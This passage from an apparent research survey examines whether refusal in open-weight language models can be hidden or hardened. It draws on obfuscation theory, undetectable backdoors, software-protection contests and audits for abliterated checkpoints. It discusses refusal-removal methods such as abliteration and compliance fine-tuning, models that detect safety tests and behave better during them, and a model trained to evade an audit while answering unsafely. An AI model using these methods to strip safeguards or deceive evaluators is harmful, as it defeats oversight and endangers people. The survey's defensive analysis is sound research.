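Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet all three conditions for every program. Their proof starts with two small programs built around two secret random strings, α and β:

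C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

C works like a password check. D takes another program as its input, runs it on α and checks whether the result is β.

Someone who can only send inputs to C and D will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. If the strings are 128 bits long, a guess at α has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. They therefore can't tell C from a program that always returns 0. But someone with the code can give C to D as an input, and D will return 1 instead of the 0 it would return for the program that always returns 0. Scrambling C's code makes no difference, because D only runs the code and the scrambled version still gives the right output.

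The rest of the proof combines C and D into a single program with a switch between them. This is harder for programs with fixed-length inputs, because the program's own code may be too long to serve as its input. Barak and colleagues handled this case by assuming that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. A language model's weights are also far too long to fit in its prompt, but that alone doesn't exempt it from the theorem.

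The final result is stronger than the two-program example. For some programs, any working version is enough to reconstruct the original source code, while someone who can only run the program can't learn even one particular bit of that code. Under common cryptographic assumptions, such programs exist even among very shallow circuits whose gates compare a count with a threshold. These gates resemble simple artificial neurons, so a method designed only for shallow networks would face the same obstacle.

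However, Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived. The theorem rules out a method that can hide every program, but it leaves open whether a particular program can be hidden. Cryptographers have built password checks that hide the password even from people who read the code. The theorem doesn't show whether a language model is more like a password check or the counterexample.

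### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their proof does not rule out. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose a developer had two versions of a model that were the same size and gave identical outputs for every prompt. One version keeps refusal in a single direction, and the other spreads it through every layer. After obfuscation, an attacker couldn't tell which version they had. But the definition doesn't rule out the attacker learning other things from the code or getting around refusal.

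Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal, but it is still worth pursuing. Barak and colleagues proved that if any obfuscation method hides the difference between two programs, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides it too, provided the developer first pads the programs to a suitable size. A developer with such an obfuscator would therefore gain little secrecy from another method.

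For more than a decade nobody knew how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator. Garg and colleagues proposed the first general candidate in 2013, but other researchers later showed its underlying assumption to be insecure, as Lu, Mazor and colleagues recount in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then gave a construction that relies on well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

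### The cost for a language model

In principle, obfuscation could add little to a program's size. Lu and colleagues proved that an efficient obfuscator must sometimes add at least about s/log s logic gates to a program of s gates, unless a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable turns out to be easy. For a program of a trillion gates, that is about 25 billion extra gates, or 2.5%, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

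Working versions take far more time and storage. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) used an early method to obfuscate a 16-gate program that recognises one 16-bit string. Obfuscation took about seven hours on a 32-core machine and produced 31 gigabytes, and running the obfuscated program once took about three hours. Since then, the methods have mostly improved in security. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge Podcast, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit with current constructions can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. PSE, a group at the Ethereum Foundation, includes obfuscation for 64 bits or more among the 2026 targets in its *Machina iO* roadmap.

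A model with 8 billion parameters does about 8 billion multiplications for each token. A circuit for one 16-bit multiplication needs very roughly a thousand gates, so each token takes several trillion gates. The resources needed for obfuscation don't grow in proportion to the number of gates, so these figures aren't enough to estimate what obfuscating a whole model would take, but they show how large the gap is.

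Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, also describe indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical. They estimate that their new method makes one stage of the process at least 2¹¹⁸ (more than 10³⁵) times faster. The speedup is this large partly because the earlier methods were so slow. The other main stage still takes nearly all the running time.

Even if obfuscation took little compute, it would remove much of the reason for releasing weights, because users could make only the changes the developer had chosen to allow, as with trusted hardware.

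### Planted behaviour that nobody can detect

Obfuscation tries to hide how a whole program works, but a developer might want to hide only one behaviour in an otherwise readable model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied this as a threat. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret key activates. With the key, the company can change a few details of any application so that the model approves it.

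They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. What they could prove depends on what the bank can inspect.

A company can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a customer who can only run the model, assuming that one-way functions exist. Even someone who reads the weights can't find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. But they may notice that the network contains something extra, because this method doesn't disguise the addition.

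If the bank can read all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For another type, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern planted in random data. The company needs to tamper only with the random numbers and can otherwise follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data.

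This existence proof shows that someone who can read every weight may still be unable to find a backdoor in them. It does not extend to language models, which have dozens of layers and whose developers train nearly all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Refusal also differs from a backdoor in that any attacker can trigger it. A backdoor stays hidden because the inputs that activate it are so rare that nobody without the key comes across one, but refusal has to respond to ordinary harmful requests. Attackers can write such requests and compare the model's activations with those for harmless ones. The theorem offers no protection against that comparison. Fool's Gold is a little closer to a backdoor because its false answers stay dormant in normal use, but anyone who abliterates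 the model activates them without a key.

### Hidden does not mean unremovable

A proof that a secret can't be recovered from a model's weights doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from removing the mechanism that uses the secret. Suppose a developer released a model that refused harmful requests unless the user entered a password, and the password was impossible to recover from the weights. An attacker could still delete the password check without learning the password.

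Obfuscation can even help remove something hidden in a program. Barak and colleagues considered a watermark that identifies a program without changing its outputs. Someone could run the marked program through an indistinguishability obfuscator without knowing where the mark was. The result would be indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the unmarked program, so the owner could no longer read the mark reliably. Refusal would survive obfuscation because it affects the outputs, which the obfuscator preserves.

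Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that users can sometimes remove a planted behaviour that does change outputs, even if they can't detect it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and relies on the identity

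x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

To add 3 and 5 modulo 100 with u = 40, the user asks the program for 3 + 40, which is 43, then for 5 − 40, which is 65, and then for 43 + 65, which is 8. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with many values of u and takes the most common result, it will almost always be right, though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

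The 2024 paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The user doesn't need to see the weights, but the inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one. The model must also be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with a small sample.

The cleaned answers may also be much less precise. In the basic method for linear functions, the error can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of input variables. With 100 variables, a model that is usually accurate to within 0.001 would give answers guaranteed only to within 2. Another version of the method has smaller errors for data whose noise is not malicious.

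Some planted behaviour resists this approach. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that when the correct answers follow no pattern, cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one. They cite a similar result by Christiano and colleagues, which uses indistinguishability obfuscation and applies to users who can read the weights. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee success to the person hiding a behaviour or to the person trying to remove it.

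Attackers can't apply the 2024 method directly to refusal. It uses many correct answers to outvote a few bad ones, but a well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests, leaving few compliant answers to outvote the refusals. There is also no known simple function that describes correct replies to written requests. In practice, attackers can fine-tune the model instead.

### A network that training cannot change

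The 2022 paper also proves that a developer can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The new network has one more layer, is of similar size and gives the same outputs. The result holds whatever the attacker trains the network to do, so it seems to offer a complete defense against fine-tuning.

The rewriting adds redundancy so that changing any one weight has no effect on the output. Gradient descent calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each weight separately. If none of these changes has any effect, the gradient is zero and training never changes the weights.

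The protection doesn't extend to attacks that change several weights together without using gradients, such as abliteration. The theorem also doesn't claim to hide the rewriting, so someone who understood it might be able to reverse it. The rewriting would also stop legitimate users from fine-tuning the model, which would remove much of what makes open weights useful.

### Proofs for published defences

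The overlap bound for DDO, the decoy defence, limits the accuracy of an attacker's estimate but doesn't prove that the model will still refuse. The formula behind MCU, the unlearning method, comes from a simplified model of training and concerns knowledge, not refusal. Neither result shows that breaking the defence would require solving a hard mathematical problem. The evidence for DeepRefusal, INSEP and Fool's Gold is mainly experimental.

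If a developer adds refusal to a model that already has dangerous knowledge, restoring the earlier weights will always remove the refusal. A proof therefore can't show that no edit removes it, only that finding one would take attackers a lot of computation. The proof would have to show this for every setting of the weights that would give the attacker a capable model that complies, including the earlier one.

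## What earlier contests over software protection show

Software makers also work without security proofs. For decades they have sold programs to people who could take them apart, and judged protections by how long they lasted and what the delay was worth. Their experience is the closest guide to what might happen to a hidden refusal signal, although released models differ from released programs in important ways.

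### Measures for obfuscated code

In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed measures that researchers still use. They imagine a small developer, Alice, who sells a program over the internet, and a rival, Bob, who wants to copy its best algorithms. Alice can't afford a long lawsuit, so she runs the program through an obfuscator, which makes the code harder to understand without changing what users experience.

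Potency is how much harder the code has become for a person to read. If E(P) is the complexity of the original program and E(P′) the complexity of the obfuscated one, then

potency = E(P′) / E(P) − 1

Complexity can be measured by a simple count, such as the number of conditions in the code. Raising that count from 10 to 15 gives a potency of 0.5.

Alice can easily raise potency without gaining anything, for example by adding an instruction that runs only if 5 equals 2. This clutters the code, but a simple tool would delete it. Collberg and colleagues therefore also measure resilience, which combines the time a programmer needs to write a tool that undoes the obfuscation with the time and memory the tool needs to run. Alice does a little better with a condition whose outcome she knows but a tool has to work out, such as whether x²(x + 1)² is divisible by 4, which is true for every whole number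 x. Resilience is highest when the obfuscator deletes information that people find useful but the computer doesn't need, such as the original names of variables, because nobody can recover it from the code.

Collberg and colleagues define cost as the extra time and memory that the obfuscated program uses. Ideally, obfuscation would be quick to apply and take exponentially longer to undo, as with public-key encryption. But they accept that an attacker with enough time and determination will always succeed. They consider it safest for the developer to keep the program on their own server and sell access to it.

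Researchers later added stealth, which is how well the obfuscated code blends in with the rest of the program. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) reports that no accepted method exists for measuring potency, resilience or stealth, and *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) criticises how researchers have defined them.

### The same measures for a hidden refusal signal

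Potency, or how much obfuscation confuses a human reader, matters little for protecting refusal. Nobody can read billions of weights as they would read code, and people who abliterate a model use tools that don't require them to understand it.

Resilience matters much more. An attacker needs little programming against DDO, the decoy defence, because repeated measurement only reruns a known procedure. Eight rounds take about eight times as long as one, far short of the exponential growth that Collberg and colleagues hoped for. The resilience of AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal with aliases, is harder to judge because the published tests used existing attacks and didn't measure how much work it would take to write a tool specifically for AMRA.

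A developer can't make refusal resilient by deleting the signal, since the model needs it to refuse. Data filtering comes closer to this kind of protection because it leaves out knowledge the model can do without.

Collberg and colleagues' 1997 definition of obfuscation required the obfuscated program to produce the same output as the original, so they could consider only the extra time and memory it used. Defences for language models rarely meet that condition. DDO doesn't slow the model down but slightly lowers the quality of conversation. AMRA greatly reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics, so AMRA wouldn't count as obfuscation under the 1997 definition.

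DDO is reasonably well hidden from an attacker who has only the defended model. A search for its altered neurons failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. But it is not hidden at all from an attacker who can compare the model with an undefended checkpoint.

### How obfuscated code fared against different analysts

*Protecting Software through Obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues, 2016) reviewed more than two decades of research to see which kinds of obfuscation had worked against which kinds of analysis. The methods of analysis ranged from matching known patterns in the code to a skilled person using every available tool, and the goals from finding a piece of data, such as a secret key, to understanding the whole program.

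Obfuscation worked best against analysts who had little time to examine each program. An antivirus company may have to check hundreds of thousands of files a day, so it relies on fast, simple methods that even basic obfuscation can defeat. Malware authors hide their code this way and benefit for as long as the company fails to recognise the program. Almost all newly discovered malware uses some obfuscation.

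Obfuscation worked much less well against analysts who could run the program and watch it. A media player may disguise its stored decryption key, but it has to reconstruct the key to play a film, and an analyst can then read it from memory. Analysts can also find the code behind a particular feature by recording the program with and without an input that uses the feature, then comparing the records. Abliteration finds the activations associated with refusal in much the same way, by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

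Schrittwieser and colleagues conclude that a patient human analyst can defeat any obfuscation that relies on software alone. Their examples include the copy protection on DVDs and the heavily obfuscated programs of Skype and Dropbox. They don't report how long each protection lasted or what the companies using it gained in the meantime, so the examples don't show whether it was useful before it failed.

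The survey has other limits. It combines published results with the researchers' judgement, and it assesses each kind of obfuscation separately, although commercial products usually combine several. Many of the more powerful analysis methods had worked only on small programs.

Some people who remove refusal resemble the hurried analyst, and others resemble the patient one. A modest defence would probably stop someone who runs a public tool with its default settings, because they would give up when it failed. But many people want to unlock the same popular open-weight model, so somebody is likely to spend more time on it. That person doesn't have to understand the model, and if they use fine-tuning, they don't even have to find where it implements refusal.

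### Hiding a key inside a program

White-box cryptography closely parallels hiding refusal in weights. It is meant to protect a secret key inside a program that the attacker can read, run and alter. Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) introduced it for AES, a standard encryption method. An ordinary program keeps the key in memory while it runs, where malware can search for it and an attacker can observe it with a debugger.

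They built the key into a network of lookup tables and scrambled the values that pass between them. Suppose one table adds a secret 3 to its input, so that 5 becomes 8. The designer also adds a random 4, so the published table turns 5 into 12, and the next table subtracts 4 before doing its own work. Someone who reads the first table sees that it adds 7, not 3. The real scrambling is far more complicated, but it follows the same principle as AMRA, in which some weights write a disguised signal and later weights compensate for it.

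Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005) presented a successful attack on the design in 2004. By analysing tables in combination instead of one at a time, they could recover the whole key in about 2³⁰ steps (roughly a billion) at worst, while trying every possible key would take up to 2¹²⁸ steps. The design had lasted two years, but the value of those two years is unknown because the attack was research and not a theft from a product.

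Designers responded with new versions, including one that Xiao and Lai proposed in 2009 to resist the 2004 attack. Researchers had broken that version too by 2012. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that attackers had defeated every early white-box design for AES and for DES, an older encryption standard. Some attackers deliberately caused errors in the program and studied the results, and others used statistical methods. Each side answered the other's published work, but designers never gained a lasting lead.

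### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests provide better measurements because they record when each program appeared and when somebody broke it. Designers submit programs containing a secret key, and anyone may download them and try to extract it. The 2017 contest, described in WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), and the next one used AES. The 2021 and 2024 contests used ECDSA, a digital signature method. The encyclopedia article *White box cryptography* gives the survival times for the last three contests.

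| Contest | Secret | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES key | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES key | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA key | 97 | 2 days at most |
| 2024 | ECDSA key | 47 | Almost 5 days |

Attackers eventually broke every entry. In 2019 three programs survived until the contest closed, but they fell 51 days after publication.

Most entries lasted a much shorter time than the winners. In 2017 a program that had survived n days had earned

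points = n(n + 1) / 2

The winning designers, from the University of Luxembourg, scored 406 points, which corresponds to 28 days. The runner-up scored 78 points (12 days), and the fifth-place team scored 36 (8 days).

The successful attackers were specialists. A team from CryptoExperts, a cryptography company, broke the 2017 winner. In 2021, one team from the security company IDEMIA broke 92 of the 97 programs (WhibOx, 2021). In 2024, a team based mainly at Germany's federal office for information security broke 46 of the 47, including IDEMIA's winning entry. IDEMIA broke the German team's entry, which had come second. The rules barred teams from attacking their own programs (WhibOx, 2024).

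Designers improved at both tasks. The longest survival time rose from 28 to 51 days between the two AES contests and from two days to almost five between the two ECDSA contests. The drop between 2019 and 2021 doesn't show that protection got worse, because the task changed from AES to ECDSA. But the gains amounted to only days or weeks, even though designers could keep their methods secret. Developers who publish a defence for refusal, as the ones discussed here have done, lose the advantage of secrecy.

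The contests may also be a poor guide to how long protection would last in practice. They attract some of the best people in the field and reward them for speed, so ordinary attackers would probably take longer. But the 2024 prizes totaled $2,000, and criminals trying to steal payment keys would have more to gain.

The delay was worth only points and a little money in the contests, but it could be worth a great deal to a company. WhibOx (2019) mentions mobile payments as one of the industry's main uses for white-box cryptography. If a payment company can replace its keys every week, a program that takes a month to break may be good enough.

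### Copy protection for games

Video games provide the best evidence that temporary protection can be worthwhile. Many publishers use Denuvo, a commercial system that makes PC games harder to copy. Attackers, known as crackers, remove the protection and share the unprotected game, so a single success makes it free to anyone willing to download it.

William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 games that used Denuvo between 2014 and 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he found that a crack in the first week after release cost the publisher about 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. heise's *Games* reports that a crack after twelve weeks made practically no difference. Protection that fails in the seventh week instead of the first therefore saves the publisher about 15% of its revenue.

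Volckmann's method assumes that the timing of cracks is more or less random. If crackers had gone for the most popular games first, comparing early and late cracks would partly reflect popularity. He found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a game was cracked, which supports the assumption. He did not have sales figures, so he estimated revenue from user reviews and player numbers. Reports of the average effect differ. Slashdot gives a loss of 19%, while HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the revenue that Denuvo protects.

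Sceptics about tamper resistance argue that once one attacker succeeds, everyone can use the result. The same is true of games, but Denuvo still earns publishers money because most of a game's sales come soon after release, and the protection only has to last that long. Volckmann suggests that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks, since many customers dislike it and it does little good by then.

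### Obscured gradients in image recognition

Machine learning has had a similar contest. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker with the classifier's weights finds these changes by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Researchers proposed many defences, and many of these relied on making the gradient useless.

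*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly. They published their results before the conference, so the defences had lasted a few months at most. That delay protected nobody in particular, since the models were for research.

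The researchers' attacks didn't need the gradient that the defences had spoiled. Some defences added a processing step, such as rounding the pixel values, that blocked any useful gradient. The researchers kept that step when they ran the classifier but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Other defences changed the image at random each time, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random changes.

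Attackers can respond to DDO and AMRA in a similar way, because both defenses corrupt their estimate of the refusal direction. They can improve that estimate by repeating their measurements, or use newer weight edits, such as ARA, that don't need it.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is only obscuring the gradient. One is that attacks developed on a different model work better than attacks developed on the defended model. Access to the defended model should help an attacker, so this result suggests that its gradients are misleading and that the model is still vulnerable. Circuit Breakers showed this pattern on Llama 3 8B, where attacks using a refusal direction from the original model worked about half the time and attacks using one from the defended model almost never did.

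One defence that didn't obscure gradients trained the classifier on attacked images, and its claims held up in the researchers' tests. ReFAT and DeepRefusal apply a similar idea to refusal by training a model with its refusal direction removed. But the defences that survived in 2018 faced an easier test, because attackers could make only slight changes to the image. People who hold a language model's weights can change the model as much as they like.

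### Whether AI favours the attacker

Most of these contests took place when taking a program apart required scarce human skill. Language models can now do part of the work. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a small password-checking program. The researchers made 22 versions, all but one obfuscated with an academic tool called Tigress, and asked the model to recover the password. Two runs hung, which left 20 results.

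| Obfuscation | Versions tested | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One technique | 6 | 4 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 |
| Heavier combinations | 7 | 0 |

Successful attempts cost between $0.43 and $6.00. The researchers then applied the strongest settings to six of the obfuscated versions the model had solved, and it solved all six again. One cost 4.5 times as much as before, but another cost slightly less.

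Next, the researchers had the same model write new obfuscation to defeat it. In one design, they split the password check into 20 pieces and hid them among 3,000 similar functions. The model solved the first version in under 12 minutes, for $2.56, by finding a searchable pattern that all the functions shared. The researchers then removed the pattern and added more false leads, and the model failed after about 46 minutes and $8.83.

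Another design hid the check inside a working encryption library. The model found the check in the first six versions but not in the seventh, even when the researchers told it that the library contained something hidden. They expect a skilled person would find it within five minutes. Like DDO, which simulates one attack during training, this design is tailored to a particular attacker and may do little against others.

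The results suggest that AI helps both sides, but they favour the defender in ways that don't apply to open-weight models. The AI model analysing the program had to do so without running it. A third design exploited this restriction by wrapping the program in 100,000 layers of encryption, which a computer can remove in about 55 milliseconds but the model could not remove within a $10 limit. Elastic Security Labs expects the defender's advantage to fade as AI agents gain the ability to run the programs they analyse. People who attack an open-weight language model can already run it as often as they want.

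Another difference is that the researchers read the model's reasoning after each attempt, corrected the weakness it had found and tried again, so they could always respond to the latest attack. A developer could do the same before a release by having AI agents attack a defence and studying how they succeed. After the release, the defence stays fixed, while attackers can keep revising their methods.

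A spending cap of a few dollars per file makes sense for a company that analyses files by the thousand. Elastic concludes that heavy obfuscation can still defeat such automated analysis. The cap matters less when the target is one popular model, because a single successful attack benefits everyone who wants an unlocked copy.

Elastic sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how people see this contest. Its tests used one small program, one AI model and only a few runs. They date from April 2026, so newer models may do better. Independent researchers would need to repeat the work with different programs and let the AI run them. In a comparable test for refusal, researchers would give AI agents a defended model, a budget and no instructions about the defence, then measure how often the agents remove refusal at each level of spending. That would show whether AI reduces the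 skill needed to adapt an attack, which matters because many people currently depend on tools that someone else has written.

### Where the comparison fails

Some differences between programs and models favour the attacker. A company can often repair a protected program after someone breaks its protection. Payment companies can replace keys, and game publishers can use a newer version of Denuvo for the next game or update. A model developer can protect the next model better, but can't change the copies of the weights that people already have.

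Models also tolerate approximate edits. A decryption key with one wrong bit is useless, but an attacker with a poor estimate of the refusal direction can still remove much of a model's refusal. For example, untrained random decoys gave Llama-3-8B little protection from abliteration. Attackers who don't know how a model refuses can also retrain it until it complies, an option they don't have against a game's licence check.

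Falsified answers are an exception that favours the defender. Crackers know they have succeeded when the game runs, and WhibOx attackers can check a key immediately, but someone who abliterates a model protected by Fool's Gold gets fluent answers and may not find out that they are wrong. None of the earlier contests tested a protection like this, so we can infer little from their results about how long it would last.

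The biggest difference is that delaying attackers is much more useful for games than for AI models. A game earns most of its money in the first few weeks, so protection that lasts six weeks covers most of its sales. Instructions for a weapon are about as dangerous two years after a model's release as on the first day, so if the model's protection fails after six weeks, most of the harm it could do is still to come.

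Competition between models limits the value of protection from the other direction. Once people can download an equally capable model without refusals, protecting the older one achieves little. For a given model, then,

value of the delay = harm avoided per week × weeks until someone breaks the protection or releases an equally capable unprotected model, whichever comes first

If such a rival appears after 26 weeks, protection that lasts six weeks covers 23% of the time in which it could matter, and protection that lasts a year is no more useful than protection that lasts 26 weeks. If the rival appears after four weeks, even perfect protection helps for only four weeks. Developers therefore gain most from hardening a model whose dangerous abilities are well ahead of every unprotected alternative, and Russinovich proposes using Fool's Gold for such models.

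Even a short delay could be useful if other people use it well. If every developer's protection held for three months, attackers would always be using models about three months behind the best protected ones. Software companies could spend that time using the newer models to find and fix security flaws before attackers had the same help. Three months would help much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better screening take years.

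Nobody has yet measured either quantity in the formula for a language model. Researchers have timed attacks on defended models in the laboratory, but not on a popular model after its public release. The harm avoided per week is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people would misuse an unlocked model and what they could do without one. Volckmann could estimate the value of delay for games because he had a weekly record of sales from reviews and player numbers, but no similar record of misuse exists.

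## What hiding costs auditors and evaluators

Developers, outside testers and academic researchers also look for refusal inside a model. They measure the same activations as attackers and make similar edits to find out how dangerous the model is. A defence that misleads attackers may also mislead these evaluators, and a test that underestimates the danger could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

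### Reading a model's activations

Evaluators read activations because a model's answers can be misleading. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models can detect a safety test and behave better during it, so passing is weak evidence of safety. It proposes that auditors train probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict whether the model is being tested or in real use. If a probe consistently beats chance, the model's activations contain information it could use to behave differently when tested.

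Hiding makes a probe that performs at chance harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the probe may be measuring in the wrong place. INSEP makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. On Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced the simplest probe to chance, but a probe along a better-chosen direction still separated the requests almost perfectly. An auditor who relied on the simplest probe would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't tell them apart. Brugere and colleagues cite research in which models kept their behaviour while their activations evaded classifiers, and they say INSEP trains for the same property.

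The effect on other probes has to be inferred. INSEP's standard version acts on the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues detected dangerous requests using a harmfulness signal that appears at a slightly earlier token, so a probe there might still work. AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal with random aliases, could disrupt a probe trained on an undefended copy of the model because it changes what later layers receive. Truong measured AMRA's effects on refusal and general ability, but not on probes.

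### Testing dangerous abilities with refusal switched off

Refusal can hide what a model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before release. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After further training that removed refusal and improved its biological skills, the model scored higher than the experts.

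Few developers report tests of this kind. For the August 2026 version of their review, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and several image and video models. They found tests on a deliberately altered model only in the gpt-oss documentation, and they found no mention of training to resist tampering in any of it. Developers may have done such work without reporting it. Casper and colleagues selected the models in October 2025, so their survey doesn't cover newer ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They warn that without shared tests, developers may miss harmful abilities or add superficial safeguards that only improve their test results.

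When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, it then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. Some of the training material was laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles.

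The altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On these, the model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Cybersecurity training produced no clear gain, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. None of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

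According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. They also didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models.

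### How a defence could distort these tests

OpenAI removed refusal by fine-tuning, which defences such as INSEP and DDO aren't designed to stop. An evaluator with a large budget could probably get past them the same way. A researcher with one GPU may use abliteration instead, and would be more likely to get a misleading result. The table separates measured effects from those inferred from how the defences work.

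| Defence | Test | Likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRA or DDO | Abliterate the model, then ask dangerous questions | Ability looks too low because the model still refuses | Refusal measured, effect on ability scores inferred |
| INSEP | Compare average activations on harmful and harmless requests | The model seems unable to tell them apart | Measured |
| Fool's Gold | Abliterate the model, then check written procedures for errors | Ability looks too low because of false details | Measured |
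| Fool's Gold | Abliterate the model, then check answers for expected content | Answers look more useful than they are | Measured |
| Fool's Gold | Ask multiple-choice questions | No clear error | Measured |

Fool's Gold trains a model to give falsified answers after abliteration, and the effect on an evaluation depends on what the test checks. Russinovich falsified details in 24 high-scoring answers from undefended models, and none lost any marks on the content checks. Such a check would still show that a model trained this way could discuss the subject, but it would overstate how much the model's answers could help an attacker. Checking the procedures for errors would understate what the model could tell someone who got past the falsification.

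Training the model to comply, as OpenAI did, might not solve this problem. When Russinovich rewarded a defended model for compliance, more than half of its answers still had fatal flaws. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on questions with known answers. This might repair a model that falsifies its answers, but an evaluator would then struggle to separate the model's original knowledge from what the training added. In Russinovich's repair experiment, defended and undefended models ended up equally accurate after training on the same outside answers, so most of their remaining accuracy reflected the new data.

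Evaluators may have an advantage over most attackers because they may already know the correct answers. If they checked every detail of 64 answers to each request from the defended Qwen3-14B, they would find a fully correct procedure for 42% of requests. Without the correct answers, combining the most common details across 64 attempts succeeded for only 8%. Evaluators could also look for signs of the defence. Classifiers that read activations recognised flawed answers much better in the defended model than in undefended ones, where they ranked a flawed answer above a sound one at most 66% of the time.

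### Checking whether someone has removed refusal

A platform that hosts models may want to know whether an uploaded copy has had its refusal removed. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, proposes comparing the copy with a trusted original in two ways. The first comparison uses the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured along the original model's refusal direction:

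activation ratio = (difference in the copy) / (difference in the original)

If the difference is 10 in the original and 1 in the copy, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests someone has removed refusal. The second comparison measures how much of the change to the weights follows a single pattern, because abliteration usually makes concentrated changes. Hurtado combined the two comparisons into one score and tested it on 57 publicly available copies without refusal and 37 ordinary modified models. The score ranked a copy without refusal above an ordinary modified model 95% of the time.

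Hidden refusal could cause false alarms. If a platform compared an INSEP model with its undefended original, the activation ratio might be close to zero even though the model still refused. DDO's changes to single neurons would also look highly concentrated. Hurtado didn't include hardened models among the ordinary ones, so he accepts that his false alarm rate may be an underestimate. Using the hardened release as the trusted original would avoid some of these errors. With INSEP, however, both differences could be so small that their ratio would not be very informative.

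Hurtado also trained a small Qwen model to evade his audit. Both of the audit's measurements then looked normal, yet the model gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts and kept nearly all its general knowledge. The experiment covered only one model, but it showed that training can hide a model's lack of refusal from an auditor, much as the defences try to hide a working refusal mechanism from an attacker.

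### An experiment with a scrambled model

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) tests whether researchers can still analyse a model whose internal representations have been scrambled. The scrambling is meant to protect users' privacy. If a company runs a model that accepts scrambled text, its staff may be unable to read customers' prompts.

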